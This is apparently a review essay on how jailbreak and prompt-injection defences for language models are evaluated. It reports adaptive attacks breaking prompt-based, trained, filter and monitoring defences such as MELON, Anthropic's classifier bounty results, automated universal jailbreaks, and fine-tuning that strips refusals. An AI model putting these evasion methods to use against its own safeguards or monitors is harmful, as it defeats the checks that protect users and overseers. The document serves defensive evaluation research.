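Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, and the team tested those on HarmBench. The others are meant to stop prompt injection. The team tested most of them on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's hidden instruction.

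Three of the defences add text to the prompt, on the assumption that a model will ignore an attacker's instructions if its own task is stated more clearly. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The ASR was as low as 1% under AgentDojo's static attacks, but above 95% for both defences under the search attack. RPO adds a prompt optimised against known jailbreaks. The reinforcement learning attack reached an ASR of 98% against it, and the gradient attack reached 96%.

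Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign instead train the model on examples of attacks, in the hope that it will also resist new ones. Meta SecAlign had reported an ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, and the search attack raised this to 96%. The reinforcement learning attacker reached 100% against both StruQ and Circuit Breakers. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Schwinn and Geisler had already reached 100% against Circuit Breakers by making three changes to an attack from the defence's original evaluation.

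Four defences are filters trained to tell known attacks from harmless text. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the search attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The attacker could see each filter's confidence score, which an outsider often can't. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless text. PIGuard already had this problem, and the agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without a defence.

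The last two defences assume that the attacker doesn't know something about them. Data Sentinel gives a model a hidden test task along with the untrusted text, and treats failure on the task as a sign of injection. Its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the reinforcement learning attacker got past it every time and redirected the model to the wrong task, with over 80% accuracy on that task. MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. The search attack reached a 76% success rate when the attacker didn't know about the second run, and 95% when the attacker knew the design. MELON's developers could reword the dummy request if it leaked, but they had already published the design.

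| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Search | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini: static | Search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 0% | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% | 45 |
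| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% | 110 |

*ASR on AgentDojo, from Nasr and colleagues. The medians cover only cases in which the search attack succeeded.*

The static attacks never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a developer who tested only on that model could have reported a 0% attack success rate for a defence that did nothing. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, three of the defences barely reduced the success rate of even the static attacks. The 1% result for Spotlighting matches a test in which the team added it to Meta SecAlign, where static attacks succeeded only 5% of the time without it.

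Nasr and colleagues warn that their scores are not comparable across all 12 defences, because the benchmarks and attackers differ. Even within the table, the ranking depends on the model. Spotlighting made almost no difference on Gemini 2.5 Pro but had the lowest attack success rate of any defence on GPT-5 Mini. They expect that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini in most cases, but did not test this.

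### Learning the test set

Let $L(D,A)$ be the ASR of attack *A* against defence *D*. A developer with a fixed attack $A_0$ adjusts the defence until $L(D_0,A_0)$ is low, then publishes that figure. An attacker who sees the finished defence can choose any attack from the permitted set $\mathcal{A}$, and so can achieve

$$\max_{A\in\mathcal{A}}L(D_0,A)\;\ge\;L(D_0,A_0)$$

The two sides are equal only if the old attack $A_0$ is as good as any other against the new defence $D_0$. That is unlikely, because the developer chose $D_0$ to make $A_0$ fail.

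A machine learning model usually does reasonably well on new inputs because they come from the same source as its training examples, but an attacker deliberately looks for inputs unlike those examples. R2D2's developers, for instance, trained it to resist GCG, but *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* reports a 100% attack success rate against it with a different method, with GPT-4 as the judge. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) likewise found that training on attacks leaves a model brittle if the examples cover too few strategies.

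An adaptive attack may also do better simply because it is stronger, whether or not it is fitted to the defence. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, provide a way to separate the two effects. They tested eight defences on 100 prompt injection cases, using agents built on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. Without a defence, plain injections succeeded 56% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. Most of the defences lowered these rates, but white-box adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against all eight.

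For two of the defences, the team also tried attacks optimised without regard to the defence. On the Llama agent, these succeeded 8% of the time against a defence that paraphrases incoming text, while attacks adapted to the paraphrasing succeeded 54% of the time. Against a perplexity filter, the figures were 22% and 61%. Each adapted attack usually worked best against the defence it was made for. Adapting the attack to the defence therefore made a large difference, at least for small models and an attacker who has the weights. Zhan and colleagues tested each defence by itself, so a combination might have done better.

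The gap is sometimes narrower. In the 2026 study of training on attacks, the average attack success rate across defences on the small model Qwen3-4B rose from 21.7% under the best static attack to 41.8% under the best adaptive one. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested two jailbreak defences, Llama Guard 3 (a filter) and SafeHarbor, on HarmBench with two adaptive attacks. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98% of requests without a defence, 97.9% with Llama Guard 3 and 93.4% with SafeHarbor. X-Teaming succeeded on 50% without a defence, 39.9% with Llama Guard 3 and 35.2% with SafeHarbor. Both defences helped somewhat against X-Teaming but little against AutoDAN-Turbo, so a developer who tested with only one attack would have got a misleading picture of how well they work.

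### People and search programs

In 29 of the scenarios that Nasr and colleagues tested, the competition participants and the search attack both tried to break the same defence on the same model. The participants succeeded in all 29, and the search attack succeeded in 69%. Nobody had told the participants which defence, if any, was in place, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions in real time and work out why an attempt had failed.

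However, a scenario counted as a human success if any participant broke it, and up to several hundred people tried each one. As with repeated attempts, at least one success is likely even if each person has only a small chance. The search attack got a single run of up to 800 queries, and its results varied a lot between runs, so several runs would probably have done better. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search attack. The crowd did better than one run of one program, which is a good reason to include people in a test but weak evidence that a typical human tester is better than a program.

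Automated attacks have also improved since then. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote and tested new white-box attack algorithms in a loop, starting from a library of more than 30 published ones. Their best algorithm made the 70-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign output a chosen word in 100% of test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. The agents had developed it on unrelated models, so its success came more from better optimisation than from knowledge of the defence. When the agents worked directly against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a filter model from OpenAI, their attacks succeeded on 80% of requests about weapons of mass destruction, compared with 48% for the best published method.

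*Claudini* proposes that this kind of automated attack become the minimum test for any new defence. The claim by Tramèr's team that nobody could automate adaptive attacks now looks too strong. But the agents mostly recombined existing methods and did much worse without the library, so they may miss weaknesses that take a new idea to find.

### Defences that have held so far

The defences that have done best in adaptive tests mostly don't rely on the model's own judgment. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks from a program that tried to extract secrets from the model and revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with their default safety settings, revealed all the secrets within 10 rounds, and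 Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer. The only defence that didn't fail was ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Code can do this reliably when the developer knows which secrets to look for, but nobody can list all harmful advice in the same way.

Progent, a defence for agents, uses fixed rules outside the model to decide which actions the agent may take. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, found that it reduced the average ASR from 25.8% to 4.2%. Under an attack written specifically for Progent, the ASR was 2.6%. A good adaptive attack should do at least as well as a fixed one, so the lower figure suggests this attack was weak. The researchers used one handwritten template on one small model, and say their result is consistent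 with such rules being harder to defeat but does not establish it.

Nasr's team left out a related group of defences, including one called CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Injections would have been bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. These defences suit only some tasks and make agents somewhat less useful. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Rules about an agent's actions also do little to stop jailbreaks in which the user wants forbidden text.

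Anthropic's layered classifiers have one of the better records against human attackers who adapt their jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues report that in more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, nobody found a jailbreak for the newest version that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. Participants in the bounty programme had not found one for the preceding version either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

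### Should the attacker have unlimited computation?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computation because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Encryption also depends on the attacker's limits, but breaking good encryption would take more computation than anyone has. A defence that fails after a day on a cluster of graphics processors doesn't provide that protection. Athalye's team likewise argued in 2018 that a defence is no more robust than another just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

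Other researchers, including Ehghaghi and colleagues, aim only to make attacks not worthwhile. Their case is stronger if no defence can be perfect. Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". They also cite Anthropic's adaptive tests of prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where the attack success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. Someone who assumes unlimited attempts would call that defence broken, but it would stop most attackers who get only one or two tries.

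For most of the 12 defences, this disagreement matters less than it seems. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the successful searches needed a median of 14 to 46 queries, depending on the defence. These searches used few resources, even counting the computation of the model that wrote the attacks. Most of these defences would therefore also fail a test that set a reasonable limit on the attacker's resources.

Some of these defences still made attacks harder, but this is lost in an all-or-nothing verdict. The median number of queries was 14 for Llama 3.3 70B and 37 for Meta SecAlign, which is the same model with extra training. In one competition scenario, MELON cut the share of human submissions that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning from 11.1% to 0.4%. If submissions were independent, an attacker would need 6 for an even chance of success without MELON and 173 with it. In another scenario,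 submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with the PromptGuard filter (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). These rates depend on who took part, but they are closer to what a company needs to know when choosing a defence. Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as a limited extra layer because filters stop some unsophisticated attackers.

Estimates of the effort or money needed to break a defence hold only for the attacks that exist when the estimates are made. The agents in *Claudini* outperformed published methods that had the same computation budget. People had spent about 3,700 hours attacking a version of Anthropic's classifiers and found one universal jailbreak. The automated attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), which learns only whether the classifier has blocked each query, found universal jailbreaks for a later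 version for about $330. The attack cost about $210 against the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5.

That price leaves out most of what the attack required. Davies and colleagues spent months developing the method, while Anthropic designed the classifiers to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets. The attack also took 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's, and the classifiers flagged many of them. OpenAI had exempted the team's accounts from enforcement. Repeated flags would probably have gotten an ordinary account banned.

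## Which defences does each choice of attacker produce?

Account bans work only against people who need an account. Most other safeguards also depend on an assumption about the attacker, and they can fail or be needlessly expensive if that assumption is wrong.

| Assumption about the attacker | Resulting defence | If the assumption is dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Writes unnatural text | Perplexity filters | Attacks in fluent prose get through |
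| Reuses known attacks | Rapid patching | A new attack works until the provider discovers it |
| Is a novice who needs many detailed answers | Safety classifiers on inputs and outputs | An expert may need only one answer, or may find a way past the classifiers |
| Is visible to the provider | Monitoring and bans | The attacker carries on with new accounts, another company's model or downloaded weights |
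| Holds the weights | Tamper-resistant training, filtered training data | Legitimate users lose knowledge that the provider could have protected in other ways |

### Strange text and familiar attacks

A perplexity filter blocks improbable sequences of words or symbols, such as the optimised strings that GCG produces. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested 15 defences, including a perplexity filter, against five attacks chosen from an initial 19 to represent the main types. On two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, the perplexity filter reduced the five attack success rates by a relative average of 19% (a fall from 50% to 40% would count as 20%). PromptGuard, a small filter trained to recognise attacks, reduced them by 54%. The perplexity filter also lowered the quality of the models' answers to ordinary questions by 8.9%, compared with 0.8% for PromptGuard. The perplexity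 filter probably had so little effect on attack success because three of the five attacks use readable templates or text from a language model.

Rapid patching assumes that most attackers copy jailbreaks from someone else. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic looks for these jailbreaks by paying for reports and hiring firms to watch public forums and black markets. When a new jailbreak turns up, a language model generates many variants, and Anthropic trains a classifier to block them, usually aiming to finish within days or weeks. Anthropic found in its research that this greatly reduces the success of similar attacks and has a smaller effect on dissimilar ones.

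Luo and Han's tests of undefended models show the same limit. Three well-known templates that give the model a fictional persona succeeded on at most 1% of requests to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Unaltered requests succeeded more often, 7% of the time on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude Sonnet 4, probably because developers have trained newer models to resist these personas. But a different kind of template, with a larger query budget, succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% to Claude Sonnet 4.

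Developers don't always patch even public attacks. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) took a jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 and tried it on the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It worked unchanged on every harmful request they sent, after about 15 minutes of effort.

### From the novice to the universal jailbreak

Anthropic designed its safeguards against weapons misuse to stop attackers with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, from getting help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. These attackers may be individuals or groups. Specialists told the company that such weapons projects require a lot of knowledge and skill and often fail. Anthropic concluded that a model would be most dangerous if it gave repeated help over a long period, so its protections are not meant to keep single, commonly available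 facts secret.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, derive their success criterion from the same attacker. Novices can't check the science, so they need a method that reliably produces accurate answers. They also need help with most of the steps, and general knowledge is not enough to carry them out. The team therefore defines a universal jailbreak as a method that reliably bypasses the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and gets highly detailed, specific answers.

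A simple model shows why stopping universal jailbreaks might be enough. Suppose a project has *N* steps, and the attacker gets a detailed answer for each with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance of getting all of them is

$$P(\text{all } N \text{ steps})=q^N$$

At *q* = 60%, the attacker has a 0.6% chance of completing ten steps and a 0.004% chance of completing twenty. Sharma and colleagues use a version of this model that also allows for partial answers, but only as an illustration. The conclusion depends heavily on the attacker. Someone who can retry each failed step with another jailbreak might raise *q* to 95%, and so complete ten steps 60% of the time. An expert who already knows nine of the ten steps needs only one answer, and gets it 60% of the time at the original *q*.

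This threat model also suggests checking the model's output. Attackers can disguise a request in many ways, but a novice eventually needs detailed instructions on one of a few subjects, and a classifier can look for those instructions in the output. A second classifier checks the input, partly to catch requests for a disguised answer.

To build the classifiers, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. A model without safety training then generates example questions and answers for each kind. Anthropic translates and rephrases the examples, adds known jailbreak styles, and trains the classifiers on the results. If the threat changes, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples.

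The output classifier works while the model is still writing. After each word fragment $t_k$, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops at the first *k* for which

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid t_1,\dots,t_k)>\tau$$

A lower threshold $\tau$ stops more harmful answers but also increases over-refusal.

### The 2025 test

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a platform for security bounties, and 183 actively participated. They tried to get answers to ten prohibited questions about weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and so describe the total as over 3,000 hours. The participants knew the system's design. For most of the programme, they learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once.

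A language model graded each answer against a rubric, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as much as a typical answer from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. The team then applied a stricter criterion, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave. No report met it on more than five questions, and no participant met it on more than six across all their reports. The stricter criterion makes the defence look stronger, so the result under the first criterion is more relevant to a developer worried about missing a dangerous jailbreak.

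Even that result may overstate what attackers obtained. Many of the best reports scored well because the answers were very long or because the participant had reworded the question to be more innocent. Sharma and colleagues think the participants were mostly exploiting the judge.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a software error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier flagged an answer. The team did not count this as a failure of the classifiers. That is fair in a test of the classifiers alone, but a real attacker would still have benefited from the error.

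The prototype was too strict for commercial use, since it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. The overhead usually quoted for this work, 0.38 percentage points more refusals and 23.7% more computation, belongs to a later system with new classifiers for chemical weapons. The study tested that system only with automated attacks, whose success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. The increase in refusals was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, and according to Anthropic it was not statistically significant. The study therefore did not show low overhead and resistance to human attackers in the same system.

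In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of its safeguards focused on chemical weapons for a week. Nobody got all eight questions answered in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that only one of the four had found a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline, partly because the participant had supplied parts of one answer. Counting only universal jailbreaks makes sense if the danger is a single method that anyone can copy, but if the danger is an attacker who just wants the eight answers, all four participants succeeded.

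### The January 2026 successor

Later tests showed that attackers could scatter a question through harmless material, or get an answer that looked harmless when a classifier checked it without the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore introduced an exchange classifier, which assesses each answer together with the question. It used 50% more computation than the previous generation.

To reduce the cost, they put a cheaper check in front of it. The cheap check can afford to be oversensitive because the exchanges it flags go to the better classifier instead of being refused. In the final version, the cheap check is a probe, a weighted sum of signals that the protected model already computes while answering. For one 27-billion-parameter model, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per word fragment, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe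 passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the final decision depends on

$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

where a higher *z* means that the exchange looks more harmful.

Participants in a new bounty programme tried to get answers to eight weapons questions. The team counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half as much detail as the unguarded model gave.

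| System | High-risk findings | Queries | Findings per 1,000 queries | Relative computation | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

*From Cunningham and colleagues. Computation counts only the safeguards, with the previous generation set to 100.*

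Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours of red teaming. It also adds much less computation than before, about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic according to Anthropic. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the rate for its own version of the previous generation was only 0.073%, and the drop from that figure is about a third.

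The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than the discovery rates suggest. Suppose the previous generation and the exchange classifier were equally easy to break. Each of their 15 findings would then have a 226/921, or 24.5%, chance of coming from the exchange classifier's share of the queries. The chance that it would account for two or fewer is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{15}{k}(0.245)^k(0.755)^{15-k}\approx 0.25$$

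Two equally robust systems would therefore show a gap at least this large, in this direction, about a quarter of the time. The same one-sided test gives a probability of about 0.15 when the final version is compared with the previous generation. Pooling all three newer systems gives 8 findings in 993,000 queries and a probability of about 0.045. This result is stronger evidence of an improvement, but the pooling was not planned in advance. The test also treats the findings as independent, although one skilled participant may submit several related ones.

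Anthropic also changed the bounty's rules for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. The lower pay may have discouraged people from reporting jailbreaks that answered six or seven questions, which would reduce the number of high-risk findings even if the classifiers were no better.

### What the bounties ask for

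Anthropic and OpenAI both pay for universal jailbreaks, but they define full success differently.

| Bounty | Questions | Full success | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prototype | 10 | All answered with at least half the unguarded model's detail | $15,000 |
| Anthropic's public demonstration | 8 | One method that draws detailed answers to all | $20,000 |
| Anthropic's final version | 8 | All answered with at least half the unguarded model's detail | $35,000 |
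| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 5 | One prompt that answers all from a new chat without triggering moderation | $25,000, later $50,000 |

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) had ten questions, and its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had five. If a prompt had an independent 80% chance of getting the model to answer each question, it would succeed on all ten 11% of the time and on all five 33% of the time, so it would be about three times as likely to count as universal with the shorter list.

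OpenAI's condition about moderation assumes an attacker who has to avoid being noticed. In Anthropic's first programme, by contrast, participants could keep trying after the classifiers blocked them, and the company counted people as active only if they had been blocked at least three times. A real attacker would also have no grader to judge which answers were good enough.

Both companies now run ongoing private programmes on biological risks, under confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. OpenAI (2026) doubled its top reward to $50,000 in July. Higher rewards should attract more skilled attackers, so discoveries could rise after such a change even if the safeguards had not become weaker.

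### Attackers outside the programme

A safeguard's test results depend heavily on who attacks it. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but outside experts did. In February 2026, an automated attack also got past Anthropic's classifiers, which had stopped nearly all human testers.

According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, Anthropic confirmed that the automated attack would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. This does not directly refute a claim about novices, because a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the method, even with UK AISI's help. But a threat model of novices must also include any tools that experts publish. AISI withheld the code, the jailbreaks and some details of the method. If someone released a working program, a novice might be able to run it without understanding it,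 and account enforcement would then matter much more.

### What the universal criterion leaves out

A system can pass a test for universal jailbreaks and still reveal answers to individual questions. In the 2025 test, more than 30 reports passed on the easiest of the ten questions and four passed on the hardest, so the safeguards would have failed repeatedly against an attacker who needed only the easiest answer. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that real attackers would need answered, because an average over easy and hard questions may not reflect any attacker's situation.

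The criterion is also a poor fit for cybersecurity, where a single exploit can do damage and defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. Anthropic called the bypass behind Fable 5's suspension narrow and non-universal, which left open whether it was dangerous. Anthropic's safety margin for cyber requests covers some of these cases, but it also leads to more refusals of legitimate requests.

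A claim that a safeguard works on one subject doesn't extend to others. The classifiers covered only biological weapons when Anthropic first deployed them on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The 2025 test was also limited to a chatbot answering preset questions, so it did not measure how the classifiers would perform when a model works as an agent.

Anthropic's 2025 plan gave less weight to jailbreaks that greatly reduce a model's ability, because they are unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. The company later found that strong models lose little ability under many jailbreaks, which makes this exception less useful.

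### Combining defences

A developer who doesn't know which attacker to expect can use several defences together. Luo and Han tested such combinations against black-box attacks that use a single message. They allowed attacks of the same type the same number of queries to the target model, from 5 to 80 depending on the type, so an attack with many variants repeated each one fewer times. The number of queries matters even without a jailbreak, since unaltered requests to Vicuna succeeded 58% of the time with 5 queries and 98% with 80.

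| Defences | Average reduction in ASR | Change in answer quality | Size of filters, billions of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 19.2% | −8.9% | 7 |
| PromptGuard | 54.0% | −0.8% | 0.1 |
| PromptGuard and WildGuard on inputs | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 |
| Two input filters and two output filters | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 |
| Two input filters, a change to the prompt and three output filters | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 |

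*From Luo and Han. WildGuard is a filter that can screen both inputs and outputs.*

Combining filters reduces attack success less than it would if the filters failed independently. PromptGuard alone leaves 46% of the original attack success and WildGuard alone leaves 20.1%, so with independent failures the pair would leave about 9%. Together they leave 13.3%, probably because they miss some of the same attacks. Adding the perplexity filter to the best set of three input filters raised the reduction in attack success only from 94.2% to 95.4% and lowered answer quality further.

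The largest combination also reduced ASR on two newer models, by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But with it, the two models rejected 7.6% and 8.0% of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with none without defences. With the pair of input filters, each model rejected only 1.2% of these requests, and ASR fell by 90.4% and 84.8%.

None of these attacks was adapted to the defences. Luo and Han chose the five by their success on undefended models, partly to avoid picking attacks that would make particular defences look bad. This makes the comparison fair under one budget, but the 97% figure applies only to an attacker who doesn't know about the filters or doesn't respond to them. Nasr and colleagues got past several filters with adaptive attacks, though they mostly tested the filters one at a time. An attacker would have to get past every layer at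 once, which should be harder, but Luo and Han's results don't measure how much harder.

### Attackers the provider can see

Classifiers that work in real time have to decide quickly and with little compute. Monitoring afterwards can use slower, more accurate models and look for patterns across many conversations. It happens too late to block an answer, but it can reveal a jailbreak that needs patching or an account that needs closing. AISI recommends monitoring across interactions because its automated attack is hard to stop by judging each exchange separately, but produces many flagged queries.

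Someone who already has a working jailbreak may need only a few queries and leave much less evidence. A patient attacker could also divide the work among many accounts, and Anthropic's monitoring is limited by privacy rules and by how long it keeps data. People banned by one company can also go to another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the safety of the whole field therefore depends largely on the least secure powerful models an attacker can reach.

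Knowing who the users are also lets a provider make exceptions. Anthropic exempts some organisations from certain classifiers after checking their legitimacy, security and record of following its rules. This reduces the harm that strict classifiers do to legitimate research, but it makes those organisations' accounts more valuable to steal.

### Attackers who hold the weights

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't patch their copies, and the only remaining safeguard is the model's training, which is often easy to defeat. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request that Struppek and colleagues sent without a jailbreak, but three simple attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain. The most laborious attack took about two and a half hours to develop. The team used DeepSeek's hosted service, so the attacks didn't require access to the weights.

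People who do have the weights can remove the refusals instead of working around them. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025) measures what they gain by doing so. It defines a model's effective dangerous capability as

$$C=\text{accuracy}\times\text{compliance}$$

where accuracy is the share of hazardous biology questions the model answers correctly in a multiple-choice test, and compliance is the share of dangerous requests it answers. The safety gap is the increase in *C* after someone removes the safeguards. In an invented example, a model with 80% accuracy goes from 5% compliance to 95%, so *C* rises from 0.04 to 0.76. With 40% accuracy, the same change would raise it only from 0.02 to 0.38.

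The toolkit's developers tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Further training on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers removed most refusals. The gap grew with model size, mainly because larger models knew more. Guessing probably inflates the small models' scores, and choosing the correct answer does not show that a model can give usable instructions.

Hosted models that customers can fine-tune have a similar weakness. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning could remove safeguards from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, as well as from a DeepSeek model with downloadable weights. These models are old, but any provider that offers fine-tuning still has to screen the training data and test the resulting model, because the original model's refusal rate is weak evidence of how the customised one will behave.

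Tamper-resistant training is one of two main options for developers who expect attackers to have the model's weights. Developers simulate an attacker's fine-tuning and adjust the model so that the harmful ability is hard to restore. An attacker with enough training examples and computation can teach the model almost anything, so a claim of tamper resistance needs to state how much of each it assumes the attacker has.

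The other option is to filter hazardous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. Removing the model's refusals then gains the attacker much less. But a capable model could still work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science, and an attacker may be able to supply the missing documents. Filtering is likely to work best against a novice who has neither the documents nor the skill to find them. It also withholds the knowledge from legitimate researchers, whereas a provider that controls access to its model can leave the knowledge in and exempt vetted users from the classifiers.

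## What are attack researchers, defence researchers and developers rewarded for?

The people who choose the attacker, the budget and the judge usually have a stake in the result. Academics need findings that reviewers will accept, and developers need products that customers and governments will trust. These incentives can distort the published record without anyone cheating, because there are often several defensible choices and people can pick the one that gives a better result.

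### Proving an attack and proving a defence

An attack paper claims that something exists, namely a way to defeat the system, and one working example proves it. A defence paper claims that no attack of a certain class succeeds, and a hundred failed attacks don't prove that. If $L(D,A)$ is again the ASR of an attack on a defence, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of permitted attacks, and *t* the highest rate the defender will accept, the two claims are

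$$\text{attack: } L(D,A)>t\ \text{ for some }A\in\mathcal{A}\qquad\quad \text{defence: } L(D,A)\le t\ \text{ for every }A\in\mathcal{A}$$

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that publication incentives steer researchers towards attacks. Applying a known technique to a new model can be enough for an attack paper. Reviewers expect a defence to work across models and datasets and withstand adaptive attackers, without making the system much slower or less useful. A later attack can also overturn a defence paper's findings, whereas an attack paper remains a discovery about the system even after the developer fixes the flaw.

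Zhang classified the work cited in 16 surveys of AI security and privacy and, after removing duplicates, counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24. The ratio was 2.1 for papers from security venues and 1.12 for papers from AI venues. Some large AI conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, had slightly more defence papers than attack papers.

The ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends on which surveys are in the sample. Counting repeats, the 16 surveys cite 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.40. Without one survey of black-box attacks, which cites 172 attacks and 5 defences, the ratio falls to 1.10. Leaving out only a survey of defences with mathematical guarantees raises it to 1.92. Surveys of jailbreaks also differ. One that Zhang examined cites 41 attacks and 8 defences, while a survey of jailbreak guardrails cites 35 attacks and 58 defences.

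These counts show that there are many attack papers, but Zhang's explanation in terms of rewards is an inference. Companies keep many of their defences private, so defences would look scarce even if developers worked on them constantly. Zhang also considers the reply that a field must learn how systems fail before it can protect them. That is plausible for new kinds of system, but less convincing for image classifiers, where researchers have mapped the attacks for years. In Zhang's sample as a whole, the gap between the number of attack and defence papers grew between 2017 and 2022, although defences should catch up as a field matures.

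### Convenient choices

Attack researchers can raise their success rates with a lenient judge, an old model or extra attempts. A judge that searches for refusal phrases counts many empty answers as successes. Simple repetition broke Llama 2 but rarely works on the leading models of 2026. Defence researchers can lower the rate by testing against a fixed set of known attacks or by stopping each attack early. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr's team broke had looked nearly perfect in such tests.

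The effects of these choices on the scores are well documented, but the motives behind them are not, and there are innocent explanations. Phrase lists are easy to use and make results comparable with earlier papers. Old models with downloadable weights don't change, so other teams can repeat the experiment. Adaptive attacks take skilled labour that a small university group may not have.

Attack researchers can also gain from choosing the newest model, because breaking a famous chatbot attracts attention. But the provider may update the chatbot the following week, and then nobody can check the claim. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* criticises the field for valuing record success rates against proprietary models above work that others can reproduce.

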